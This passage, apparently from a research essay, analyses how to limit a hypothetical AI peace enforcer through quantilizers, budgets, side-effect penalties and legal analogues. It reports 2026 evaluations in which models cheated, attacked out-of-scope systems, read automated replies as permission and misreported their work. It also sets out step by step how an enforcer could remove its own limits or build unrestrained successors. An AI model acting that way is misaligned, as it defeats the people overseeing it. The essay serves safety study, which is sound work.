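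An enforcer could be in this last position, because the harm from a gap in the mandate has no obvious limit and mediation earns no credit under clause A for leaving two governments on friendlier terms. The theoretical case for a quantilizer is therefore strongest when drafters can limit the benefits that the score misses. That seems feasible for a narrow task such as inspecting weapons depots, but much less feasible for keeping world peace over generations.

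Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a car was supposed to reach a finish line quickly but scored points for being far to the right, and the maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill. In another, a legged robot was supposed to hop forward but scored points for leaning forward, so the maximizer leaned until it fell over. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the true reward penalized. People provided 380 to 3,835 recorded attempts at each task.

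The quantilizers did better than the maximizer on all three tasks. They did substantially better than imitation only on the hopping task, and only when q was 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theory guaranteed anything. This is decent evidence against maximizing a flawed score, but much weaker evidence for quantilizing over plain imitation. The quantilizers learned only from samples from the base and reproduced the ideal rule imperfectly, and an enforcer would have the same two sources of error.

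A related experiment on robots had similarly mixed results. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested models that turn images and instructions into a robot's movements. The robot picked randomly from 75 candidate actions, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be picked, instead of always taking the one with the highest score. The experiment tried several degrees of randomness across 60 cases, with ten repetitions of each. No degree of randomness was best at both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error, so the random choice helped only modestly.

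### Budgets

A budget limits the means the enforcer may use and needs no base distribution. Goldilocks' Law doesn't help set a budget, because Marklund and colleagues limited how far their agent could depart from its default behaviour, not its computing power or money.

A limit on computation caps how much processing the enforcer does when looking for plans. As with the planner that drafted only ten plans, this makes a gap mostly harmless if finding the exploit takes a very long search. But some gaps are easy to find. A competent lawyer could think of absorbing a country through arrests and court orders, so an enforcer with a low limit could too. The limit would also have to shrink as the enforcer became more efficient, because the same amount of processing would allow more searching.

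Outsiders can count money, energy and machines more easily than lines of reasoning. Capping these resources deals well with the part of clause B that has no finishing point, since an enforcer with a fixed allowance can't keep buying data centres to make itself slightly more secure. The cap does little against abuses that need few resources. For example, the enforcer might need only a few conversations with one doubtful government to block its own retirement.

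Drafters could also limit which places, people and systems the enforcer may affect. If it could act only on weapons near international borders, it could not close newspapers or follow marchers home, even if clause B seemed to require it. But it could still misuse that power. If it disabled the small neighbour's defences, the neighbour might surrender without a fight, and the year would count as peaceful under clause A.

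Time limits work best against slow schemes and offer no protection against harm that is quick and permanent. An enforcer whose authority lasted five years would gain little from a plan to absorb a country over thirty, as long as its score didn't count anything after the five years. A time limit could also make the enforcer easier to retire. If its authority expired unless the major powers agreed to renew it, the enforcer would have to convince all of them to keep it, instead of keeping just one doubtful about retiring it. This would help the marchers, but it would also let an aggressor end the enforcer's authority by refusing to renew it.

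Under any of these budgets, the enforcer still tries to reduce the risk as far as it can. Take the earlier example in which warnings and diplomacy leave a 4% risk of attack and each further round of measures halves it. A budget of five rounds would stop the enforcer at about 0.1%, without anyone having to quantify the harm of each round. But if some measures cut the risk more than others, the enforcer would use its five rounds on the most effective, which could also be the most intrusive. A budget therefore works better alongside a threshold, so that the enforcer can stop before using the whole budget.

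### Penalties on side effects

Budgets count what the enforcer uses, and an enforcer can do a lot of damage with very little. A side-effect penalty measures the damage more directly, by comparing the world after an action with some baseline:

net score = mandate score − w × (change from the baseline)

Here w is the weight on the penalty. The designers don't have to list the harms, but they have to define the baseline and decide how to measure change.

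One measure, relative reachability, tracks lost options. It averages how much harder each possible state of the world is to reach than it would have been from the baseline, with no credit for states that have become easier to reach. Suppose ten futures are equally important and all are reachable from the baseline. If absorbing the small neighbour in peacetime makes four of them impossible, the score is 0.4. A penalty based on this score can discourage the plan even though the drafters never mentioned arrests or court orders.

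Another measure, attainable utility, is based on how well the agent could achieve a range of goals. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) presents it as having the same structure as relative reachability, with a set of goals in place of a count of states. In the version described by *Low impact agency* (2023), a gain in ability counts as much as a loss. That matters for clause B, because an enforcer that quietly bought most of the world's computing power could achieve more than before. Attainable utility would penalize this, while relative reachability might not unless someone else lost options. The penalty on gains is a drawback for the night-watchman proposal, which depends on the enforcer staying far ahead of every rival.

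The choice of baseline causes more trouble. If the baseline is the world as it was when the enforcer started, every later change counts against the enforcer, including changes people make. The enforcer would then have a reason to stop elections, migrations and campaigns to retire it, which is close to the lock-in that the framework is supposed to prevent. Researchers call this interference.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) tested combinations of baselines and measures on a simple learning agent in small grid worlds. One measure depended only on whether the agent could still return to the baseline state. In one grid the agent could never return to its starting state, so the penalty stayed at its maximum whatever the agent did and had no effect on its behaviour. Similarly, no enforcer in world politics could restore the exact world of its first day, so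 that penalty would soon stop restraining it.

Researchers therefore often use a baseline in which the agent does nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains that methods of this kind typically penalize departures from such a baseline. For an enforcer, however, doing nothing may mean allowing a war. If the large state will conquer its neighbour unless the enforcer intervenes, the neighbour's independence is already lost in the baseline, so absorbing it through arrests and court orders takes away few further options. Relative reachability heavily penalized this plan in peacetime but would barely penalize it here, so it offers the least protection in the crises the signatories built the enforcer to handle.

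Comparing the world with one in which the enforcer never acted also creates a bad incentive. The enforcer could stop an invasion to score a peaceful year, then reduce its penalty by letting the invasion go ahead in January, since the invasion would have happened without it. A stepwise baseline avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, but the enforcer must then predict the delayed effects of both choices. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes Kosoy's proposal to judge performance against an agent that always hands its decisions to a human. Ordinary human diplomacy might be a fairer baseline for side effects too, but it would be hard to predict how that diplomacy would have turned out.

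Minimizing side effects is itself a goal, and a system can pursue it too hard. After stopping an invasion, an enforcer minimizing change might hide what it had done, suppress news reports and discourage governments from altering their plans. It could also exploit the side-effect penalty, which is only a proxy, like the count of attacks. For example, a constitution might allow an absorbed country to regain independence through a procedure that nobody would ever complete, leaving independence reachable on paper.

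It would be safer to set a limit on side effects and let the enforcer stop reducing them once it was below the limit, since any flaw in the measure matters more the harder the enforcer pushes the measured change towards zero. The limit need not cover everything. MIRI mentions a version of quantilizing that keeps impact low only within a chosen domain. An enforcer could then be allowed a large effect on an invader's weapons but required to leave courts, elections and newspapers almost as they would otherwise have been. Somebody would still have to define the boundary between the two domains.

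## Can a limit on effort itself be evaded?

Somebody has to write down every limit described so far, whether it is a threshold, a value of q or a number of rounds. Suppose the signatories add one general limit to the mandate:

- Clause C: the enforcer shall use no more effort than it needs to carry out clauses A and B.

Clause C also has gaps. "Effort" could mean money, force, computing or all three. What the enforcer "needs" depends on how certain of peace it has to be, and under the capped version of clause A it always needs another round of measures to become a little more certain. The clause could even favour the worst plan, absorbing the small neighbour, because monitoring a border for fifty years takes far more work than a few years of arrests and court orders.

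The regress objection is that limiting effort only moves the drafting problem to another clause. If the signatories couldn't write down everything they value, they probably can't write down exactly how hard is too hard, and a clause D explaining clause C would need explaining too.

### Why a limit may be easier to write than a list of values

A limit doesn't have to describe what people want. "Draft ten plans and adopt the best" doesn't mention Taiwan, courts or marches, yet it reduces the danger from gaps in all three areas, including ones nobody has noticed. The instruction also stays the same length however many contingencies there are, whereas the minimum that Marklund and colleagues calculated for a safe goal grows with the number of contingencies the goal has to rank.

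Mistakes in setting a limit on effort also do less harm. If the right number of drafts is ten and the drafters choose twenty, the chance of finding an exploiting plan at most doubles. In the railway example, by contrast, one wrong score was enough to crash the trains.

A working limit on effort also restrains the search for ways to evade it. Suppose one draft plan in a million evades the limit, for instance by handing the search to a system without one, and such drafts outscore all the others. A planner that drafts only ten plans per decision would find one about once in 100,000 decisions. This risk is small for a single decision but accumulates over the life of a permanent institution. At 1,000 decisions a year, the chance of at least one evasion in fifty years is about 39%, and the limit might not apply to anything the enforcer did afterwards.

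The limit is much more likely to be evaded if the enforcer consults it only after searching for plans. Suppose the enforcer takes "effort" to mean money and force but not thought, so it drafts a million plans and then checks them against clause C. Each time it does this, it has about a 63% chance of finding a plan that evades the clause. The regress objection is therefore strong against a limit that the enforcer has to interpret, and weaker against one that takes effect before the enforcer interprets anything.

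### Where to put the limit

The signatories could put a limit in four places, which differ in who can check it and who can change it.

| Place | Example | Who can inspect it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mandate's text | Clause C | Anyone who can read it | The signatories, by agreement |
| The decision rule | Code that stops after ten drafts | Engineers with access to the code | Whoever controls the code, possibly including the enforcer |
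| Trained dispositions | A habit of asking before exceeding instructions | Nobody directly, though testers can observe behaviour | Developers, by retraining the system |
| Outside control of resources | A fixed supply of chips and electricity | Inspectors who can visit and count | Whoever controls the supply |

A limit in the text fails if the enforcer reads it differently from the signatories, or reads it correctly and gives it too little weight.

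A decision rule avoids arguments about what "effort" means, but it limits only the step it governs. If a neural network produces each draft by searching through many options internally, ten drafts may already involve a lot of optimization. The enforcer would also make thousands of smaller choices while carrying out a plan, and at each one it could take the highest-scoring option.

Trained dispositions can apply in situations that neither the code nor the text covers, but testers see only samples of behaviour. A disposition might hold in every test and fail in a crisis unlike any of them, or the system might recognize the tests and behave differently outside them.

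Outside controls can fail through ordinary mistakes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced four security incidents to tests in which Claude was supposed to have no internet access but a misconfiguration had given it access.

Outside controls may also weaken as systems improve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted weakness. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The network was small and had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result therefore doesn't show that these models could break into a well-guarded data centre. An enforcer able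 to disarm any state probably could, and it might not need to if it could persuade the people who controlled the electricity.

Using several limits together helps if they fail for unrelated reasons. If four limits each failed one time in ten, and the failures were independent, all four would fail at once only one time in 10,000. But an enforcer that searched hard could look for a plan that evaded all four, so the failures would not be independent.

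### Would a satisficer stay a satisficer?

The enforcer in the night-watchman proposal improves itself, so a limit also has to survive the enforcer's changes to its own design. Researchers call a design reflectively stable if a system with that design would keep it when free to change it.

Satisficing appears to lack this property. Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) starts from a simple comparison:

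expected score with a maximizer in charge ≥ expected score with a satisficer in charge

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected score, while a satisficer sometimes makes another. Replacing a satisficer with a maximizer therefore can't lower the expected score, unless others punish an agent for being a maximizer. A satisficer that could meet its standard through some complicated strategy could also meet it by turning itself into a maximizer and letting the maximizer work out the strategy. This may be the simpler option for a system that can easily rewrite itself. Armstrong concludes that, without very well-designed rules against such changes, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

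The comparison shows only that a satisficer may accept becoming a maximizer, not that it would want to. Several commenters pointed out that a satisficer that already meets its standard has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that it might not meet the standard if it remained a satisficer, and another commenter gave an example.

Sally is a satisficer who requires an expected prize of at least nine paperclips. On a game show, she tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so her expected prize before the toss is only 8.5. As a maximizer, she would refuse the nine, which raises her expected prize to exactly nine. Sally can therefore meet her standard only by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

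She could also avoid the problem by choosing a complete strategy in advance, including a plan to refuse the nine. Armstrong took this to mean that a satisficer that plans this way would already behave like a maximizer in many situations. A commenter partly disagreed, because such an agent could still use its original rule to choose among strategies whenever several met the standard.

The danger for an enforcer again depends on how demanding the standard is. Suppose an enforcer habitually accepts the first adequate plan it finds, and its mandate requires a 95% chance of peace. If ordinary diplomacy provides 97%, the enforcer has no reason to change its habit. But if the habit leaves the chance at 93%, the enforcer could comply by abandoning it.

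The enforcer could also leave its own design unchanged and build a second system that has no limit on effort. For example, it could commission a monitoring system and instruct it to make the risk of attack as small as possible. Clause C permits this because writing the instruction takes almost no effort, but the new system might keep working to reduce the risk after the enforcer was satisfied.

Drafters could require that any system the enforcer builds be equally restrained, and that its work count towards the enforcer's own limit. They would then have to decide what counts as building a system. Creating a new AI clearly counts, but the enforcer could also set other people optimizing by offering a cash prize to whoever most reduces border incidents, or by changing a ministry's performance targets. Drawing that boundary is the same kind of drafting problem as defining "attack".

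### Why quantilizers may be more stable

Unlike a quantilizer, a satisficer is indifferent between all the plans that meet its standard. If trusted peacekeepers would hand their work to an unlimited optimizer only once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with a q of 0.1 would do so at most once in 100,000. The bound covers every action in the base distribution, so nobody has to define "optimizer". This is the main reason researchers think quantilizers improve on satisficers.

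However, the bound is only as safe as the base behaviour it relies on, and people increasingly hand work to software that maximizes some measure. If one trusted official in fifty would hand a crisis to the strongest available AI system, and that choice scored well, the enforcer could do the same up to 20% of the time.

Gradual change is a further problem. A trusted engineer might make the planning software 5% faster as routine maintenance. After 100 such improvements, a limit of one hour's computing allows about 130 times as much search. The guarantee covers a single draw from a fixed base, and each of these changes could satisfy it. Whether a quantilizer that repeatedly modifies itself would remain mild over many years is an open problem.

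### How clause B could remove the limit

Clause B could also give the enforcer a positive reason to abandon its restraint. The enforcer could reason as follows:

1. A rival state is building a system that searches for plans without any limit.
2. If the enforcer keeps its own limit, the rival will probably be able to disable it within a few years.
3. A disabled enforcer can't prevent attacks, so clause B requires it to stop this from happening.
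4. The surest way to stop it is to remove the limit.
5. Clause C permits this, because the enforcer now needs the extra effort to carry out clause B.

Every step follows from a plain reading of the text. As with the movement to retire the enforcer, a capped version of clause B would give the enforcer a reason to act on even a small chance of such a rival, and a threshold version would hold it back only until the danger became serious.

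Clause B makes the enforcer protect its own capacity, which also sets it against people who try to strengthen the limit. Inspectors who reduced its supply of chips would take away some of its ability to act, much like the marchers who want to retire it. Outside control is therefore hard to combine with such a clause.

Drafters could rewrite clause B to protect only the enforcer's ability to carry out clause A within its limits, and delete the reference to clause B from clause C. Removing the limit would then not preserve anything the mandate told the enforcer to preserve. The enforcer might even defend the limit against people who wanted to remove it, which would be welcome if the limit were right but might stop the signatories from correcting a bad one. The signatories would also have to either accept that a restrained enforcer might lose to an unrestrained rival or write an exception for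 emergencies.

### How well did AI models keep to their assigned scope in 2026?

Nobody has tested an AI system with the powers of an enforcer. The closest evidence comes from tests of whether AI models stay within the scope of a task, meaning the targets and methods their instructions allow. These tests cover limits that are written down or trained into a model, but not quantilizers, or whether a system would preserve its own restraint while redesigning itself. Most were also hacking exercises, which reward a model for finding unexpected routes to a goal, and AISI and the developers often switched off safeguards that ordinary users would encounter. The failure rates therefore can't be used as estimates for an enforcer, but the failures do show how a model can break a written limit to reach a goal.

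In July, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had tested for cheating sometimes attempted it. AISI defined cheating as taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action as a shortcut to the goal, and used an automated monitor to detect it. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). These figures are minimums because the monitor could miss cases.

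In one AISI test, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model persisted until it tried to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The model's situation resembles that of an enforcer given a standard that no honest plan can meet. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, which suggests that training matters a great deal. This is encouraging, but AISI warns that the behaviour may not be easy to train away. Asking the models was not a reliable check, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

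Gaps in the instructions may have contributed to some failures. In a separate exercise covering seven models and 122 runs, AISI gave models live internet access. The instructions listed the networks the models could attack and several they could not, but according to OpenAI, they didn't cover how the models could use the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorized actions outside the simulated network, and AISI considers the missing instruction a possible contributing cause. SecurityBrief UK reported that AISI responded partly by reviewing its tests so that containment would not depend on a model choosing to respect its limits.

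Clearer wording didn't fully solve the problem in a later study. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in an environment simulated entirely by other language models, so no real systems were at risk. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set, never did. AISI then rewrote the instructions to put everything except the listed local systems out of scope, but the model still occasionally carried out complete attacks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

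Its reasons are close to what the regress objection predicts. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes recognized that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, because it considered the action harmless or because nothing explicitly forbade it. GPT-6 Astra also often asked for permission, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. A mandate that required the enforcer to consult a human panel would need to define what counts as an answer.

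AISI's main reservation is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The results also cover only one type of task. In its broader evaluations, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings can be true, but together they make it hard to certify from any single set of tests that a model will generally stay within limits.

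At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorization. The model also gave less accurate accounts of its own work, though it had become less prone to stopping before a task is complete, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (Digital Trends) reports that Jain said it was hard to balance staying in scope against pushing through obstacles. An enforcer would need both qualities, since it has to persist against an aggressor and stop at the edge of its mandate. The case doesn't prove that training for one always damages the other, and the press reports give no failure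 rates. It does show that outside control worked, because people tested the model and could still decide not to release it.

Scope violations also make it harder to measure how capable a system is. In June, the independent evaluator METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Counting cheating attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. If the signatories tied the enforcer's limits to its measured ability, the same tests could support estimates more than twenty times apart, depending on whether cheating counted as failure or success. The estimate that counts it as success matters more for safety because it includes what the enforcer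 could do by breaking the rules.

METR nevertheless found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. (OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.) METR would be more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The same doubt would apply to an enforcer that passed every scope test. According to METR, conventional testing before release can't settle the matter, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

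## What do human institutions show about moderate enforcement of imperfect rules?

Human officials rarely enforce a rule as hard as they could. Police officers overlook drivers who are slightly above the speed limit, prosecutors drop cases, and many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could pay for results. This is partly due to limited time and money, but economists and lawyers have also found reasons to hold back on purpose.

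### Why weak incentives can be best

The earlier argument for paying teachers a flat salary comes from a more general model. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider an employer who wants several things done but can measure only some of them. The worker's attention is limited, so a reward for one task makes the worker do more of it partly by doing less of the others.

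Suppose a border force has 1,000 working days a year, and people will attempt 1,400 violations unless somebody prevents them. A day of patrolling stops one attempt. A day of mediation prevents three attempts from being made, but after 200 days the mediators run out of disputes they can settle. Officials on a fixed salary do whatever their employer asks, so they mediate for 200 days and patrol for 800. Mediation prevents 600 attempts, patrols stop the other 800, and no violation succeeds.

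Now suppose the employer pays a bonus for each violation stopped. Mediation earns nothing, so the officials patrol all 1,000 days. They stop 1,000 violations instead of 800, but 400 others succeed. Even if the bonus persuaded them to work 1,200 days, 200 would still succeed.

A smaller bonus wouldn't help here, because officials who find both tasks equally tiring will choose the one that earns a bonus, however small. Holmstrom and Milgrom mainly study this case, where fatigue depends only on total effort, and show that the best bonus can be zero. More generally, they find that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for any task that competes with it for attention.

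Clause A counts attacks that happen, not attacks stopped, so it avoids the mistake in this example. But it doesn't measure self-government, which is hard to measure, so the same reasoning favours a weaker reward for preventing attacks.

In the model, the employer chooses rewards to maximize

benefit − cost of effort − ½ × r × (variance of pay)

where r is the worker's aversion to risk. The last term is the older explanation for weak incentives, which is that an unreliable measure makes a worker's pay unpredictable. An AI system has no income to worry about, so that explanation doesn't carry over. However, Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that risk aversion isn't essential. They credit the economist George Baker with a model in which an imperfect proxy leads the worker to put effort into the wrong situations, so the best incentives are again weaker than standard theory suggests. Baker's version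 fits an enforcer better. A superhuman system might have plenty of attention for both patrols and mediation, but it could still put its effort into absorbing the small neighbour.

Some business practices fit the theory. Franchisees face strong incentives, while managers of identical company-owned stores receive no incentive pay. Electronics firms tend to employ their own sales staff rather than use outside representatives when some of the work is hard to measure.

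In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes his career as a move from models focused narrowly on pay to models in which firms make extensive use of non-financial instruments, such as restrictions on what else a worker may do. A salesperson on commission can be allowed more personal business during working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission gives the salesperson a reason to return to work. An AI enforcer whose score gives it only a weak incentive would likewise need tighter restrictions on its methods.

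Another tool is to split the job, assigning easily measured tasks to one post with strong incentives and the rest to another. One AI system could count missiles in depots, with a strong reward for accuracy, while a second handled disputes with a much weaker reward. If the first system could do nothing except count, it would have little opportunity to damage self-government.

The theory doesn't explain why an enforcer on a fixed salary would work at all. A person on a fixed wage usually does some work anyway, out of habit, pride or fear of dismissal. But an AI system whose score is the same whatever it does has no reason to prefer one action to another, so its good behaviour must have another source, such as imitating trusted peacekeepers. The argument for a weak reward therefore applies only to systems that already behave decently without one.

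### Turning a speed limit into code

In 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues presented an experiment on automating a simple rule, the speed limit. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were computer science students at West Point. They had two weeks to write a program that issued mock tickets, using speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a realistic set of speed limits. The researchers asked one group to implement "the letter of the law" and gave another a detailed specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

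In one study, 52 programmers working separately wrote programs to issue speeding tickets for a drive of about an hour. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Those that followed the letter of the law tended to issue far more tickets than a police officer would. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers attributed the variation to the programmers' assumptions, such as whether to punish every violation or follow the law's intent and tolerate minor ones.

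The programmers all had the same speed data, but they disagreed because they had to decide whether consecutive readings above the limit were one offence or many. If a sensor takes one reading a second, ten minutes of slight speeding could mean one ticket or 600. People who wrote speed limits for officers with radar guns never had to settle this. The car also exceeded the limit on hills when its cruise control was set to exactly that speed, which is a reason to allow some tolerance.

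The researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All but one said no, and she would agree only if she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

Clause A would need similar decisions about how to count attacks. If police from a large state spend thirty days in Taiwan and make 200 arrests, the enforcer could count no attacks, one, thirty or 200. A system that watches continuously has to choose, though monitors who visited twice a year might never need to.

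The programmers were students without legal training, but legal expertise didn't prevent errors in another study. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked fifteen teams to turn part of the US bankruptcy code into software that advised users. Six of the teams paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Even these teams' tools mostly gave incorrect advice and made the law seem stricter than it is, and the participants didn't notice. These teams were small and inexperienced, but they had a statute to work from, legal help and no opponent trying to exploit the result.

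Baseball is a case with experienced professionals and much more time. The rulebook precisely defines the strike zone, the area above home plate that a pitch must pass through to count as a strike if the batter doesn't swing. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) found that the American major league still spent seven years working out how to automate its enforcement, and that the machine tested in major league games in 2025 enforced a different zone from the rulebook's. The league also chose to have a human umpire call each pitch instead of letting the machine make every call. Teams may appeal to the machine until they have lost two challenges.

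In a 2024 league survey, 54% of players and coaches preferred this system, 38% preferred human umpires alone, and 8% wanted full automation. Among fans, the figures were 47%, 30% and 23%. Players and coaches mostly didn't want a machine to enforce a clear rule every time, even though it could.

A framework could copy baseball's challenge system by having a human panel rule first on a disputed incident and the enforcer step in only if a state appeals. That might work for arrests in Taiwan, but it would be useless once tanks had crossed a border. A large state could also provoke its neighbour into wasting its challenges on small incidents. The stakes are much higher than a bad call in baseball, because a state that runs out of challenges could lose its territory.

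### Discretion not to enforce

In many legal systems, officials who know about a breach can decline to act if they decide the case doesn't deserve the usual response. The rule itself doesn't change. Hartzog told Ars Technica that automation removes this "wiggle room", because programmers have to predict every circumstance before enforcement begins.

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that legislators wrote many laws assuming that officials would be lenient and short of time. They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and propose that a government that automates one stage should deliberately keep human judgment or some other inefficiency in the rest. For example, a red-light camera might detect violations automatically while a person decides which drivers to fine.

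Under clause A, the enforcer could use satellites to detect every troop movement, but a human panel would decide whether an incident was an attack and whether to respond. If a patrol got lost in fog and crossed a border, the panel could note the breach and do nothing. Under clause B, the panel could likewise leave a march alone even if a strict reading of the clause called for action. Hartzog and colleagues point to Gandhi and Martin Luther King as lawbreakers whom a perfect enforcement system would have stopped.

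Giving this discretion to the enforcer would do much less. If clause A let the enforcer decline to respond, an enforcer that maximizes its score would decline only when doing so raised its score. It might ignore the arrests in Taiwan because an absorbed state can no longer be attacked. Permission to hold back only restrains an official who wants to use it, so someone other than a maximizing enforcer has to make the decision.

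Some evidence suggests that a mild response can achieve a lot. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) used speed-camera records covering more than a million cars. After drivers received a ticket, their speeding rate fell by a third and reoffending fell by 70%, while higher fines had little additional effect. If governments reacted similarly, a prompt warning might secure much of the compliance that a harsher penalty would. But a government planning an invasion has far more at stake than a commuter, and it has probably already considered the risk of a response.

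### The proportionality test

Discretion concerns whether to respond, and proportionality mainly concerns how strongly. Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries use a proportionality test to decide whether a government has gone too far in pursuing an acceptable aim. The test usually has four steps. The right-hand column applies them to the worst plan from the earlier quantilizer example, in which a large state is massing troops on its small neighbour's border.

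| Step | Question | Absorbing the neighbour through arrests and court orders |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Does the measure serve a purpose the law accepts? | Yes, it is meant to prevent an attack |
| Suitability | Can the measure help to achieve that purpose? | Yes, it gives a 99.99% chance of peace |
| Necessity | Would a milder measure work equally well? | No, the next best reaches only 97% |
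| Balance | Is the gain worth the harm? | No, a state loses its independence for three percentage points |

The plan passes the first three steps. The necessity step has the same weakness as the capped version of clause A, because a harsh measure counts as necessary if it is slightly more certain to succeed than a milder one. Only the last step, where somebody has to weigh independence against safety, provides any protection.

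A threshold makes the third step much more useful. If the mandate requires only a 90% chance of peace, stationing peacekeepers on the border is enough, so anything harsher is unnecessary. The threshold alone would let the enforcer choose any plan that met it, but the third step would require the mildest one. Someone would still have to rank plans by harshness, and a few arrests might look milder than a border lined with armed peacekeepers. An enforcer searching for the mildest plan would tend to find plans whose harshness the ranking had underestimated.

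A human court could do the balancing instead. It would compare only the measures in front of it, which is much easier than ranking every possible outcome in advance, as the drafters would otherwise have to do. But like any human panel, it would probably depend on the enforcer for figures such as 97% and 99.99%.

Rost applies a similar idea to the mandate as a whole. A higher authority may take over a problem only after lower levels of government have shown that they can't handle it, and the authority's scope must be proportionate to that failure. By this standard, clause A is easier to justify for wars between major powers than for border incidents that regional organizations already manage. Rost considers this one of the problems that good institutional design could solve.

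### When officials choose whom to pursue

The main objection to this leniency is that someone has to decide who receives it. The New York Times' *The Benefit of Having the Same Name as a Police Officer* (2018), an opinion piece on bias in law enforcement, mentions a study in which judges gave shorter sentences to defendants who appeared in court on their birthdays. Judges were also less likely to grant asylum if they had just granted it to the previous applicant. An AI enforcer might ignore birthdays but respond to something equally irrelevant, such as how a government words its complaint. Hartzog and colleagues accept that automation can reduce bias by applying one standard to everyone.

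Weaker parties are especially exposed when officials can't pursue every breach. Officials then have reasons to favour complainants who can make trouble for them, and a small state without allies can make little trouble. A good overall record could hide this. If an enforcer responded to 95% of breaches but the other 5% were all against the same small state, that state might have no protection.

Patchy enforcement also leaves governments unsure whether the enforcer will help them, so they may rearm, and their neighbours may rearm in response. The National Academies' *Managing Speed* lists both consistent enforcement and public support as requirements for drivers to obey speed limits. Even strict enforcement can fail if most drivers don't regard a limit as legitimate, because violations can overwhelm the police and courts.

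Drawing responses at random removes favouritism but creates a new grievance, because identical cases can be treated differently. Hot Air's *Why robocops need to be less efficient than human cops* (2014) considers a program that tickets only one speeder in four, and asks what officials would tell the family of someone killed by a driver the program had let go. The same objection applies to a quantilizer. It could give two small states facing identical threats different protection, and the one protected by sanctions instead of peacekeepers might be invaded. People accept lotteries for jury service because not everyone needs to serve, but the enforcer could send peacekeepers to both states.

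Publishing the enforcer's priorities would answer some of these complaints. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report to a US federal body on administrative procedure, recommends that agencies publish their risk assessments, consult the people affected, audit their AI systems and retire those that don't work well enough. If an enforcer published its response to every breach, a small state could show that it was being neglected.

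Publishing an enforcement threshold also lets aggressors know what they can get away with. If police announce that they ignore anything less than 10 miles per hour over the limit, many drivers will treat that higher speed as the limit. If the enforcer announced that it ignored incursions by fewer than fifty soldiers, it could expect many incursions of just under fifty. Karanicolas advises agencies to withhold information only if releasing it would clearly harm enforcement and that harm would outweigh the public interest. The enforcer could publish the factors it considers and account for each decision afterwards, without announcing an exact threshold.

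The other common reply is review. At the conference where Hartzog presented the speeding experiment, the moderator, Harry Surden, suggested during a discussion of automatic copyright takedowns that appealing should be as easy as the takedown. Similarly, a small state should be able to appeal against inaction without hiring a large legal team. But Karanicolas warns that human review of automated decisions isn't always meaningful. A panel with five minutes per case will probably approve almost everything.

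### What the parties could accept

In a pluralist framework, the parties can't justify leniency by appealing to values that only some of them hold. Rost draws on John Rawls, who held that political power must be justifiable by reasons accessible to all citizens, and Thomas Christiano, who requires institutions to treat people as equals in ways they can recognize. A published rule that applied to every state could meet both standards, but an unexplained decision to let one breach pass would meet neither.

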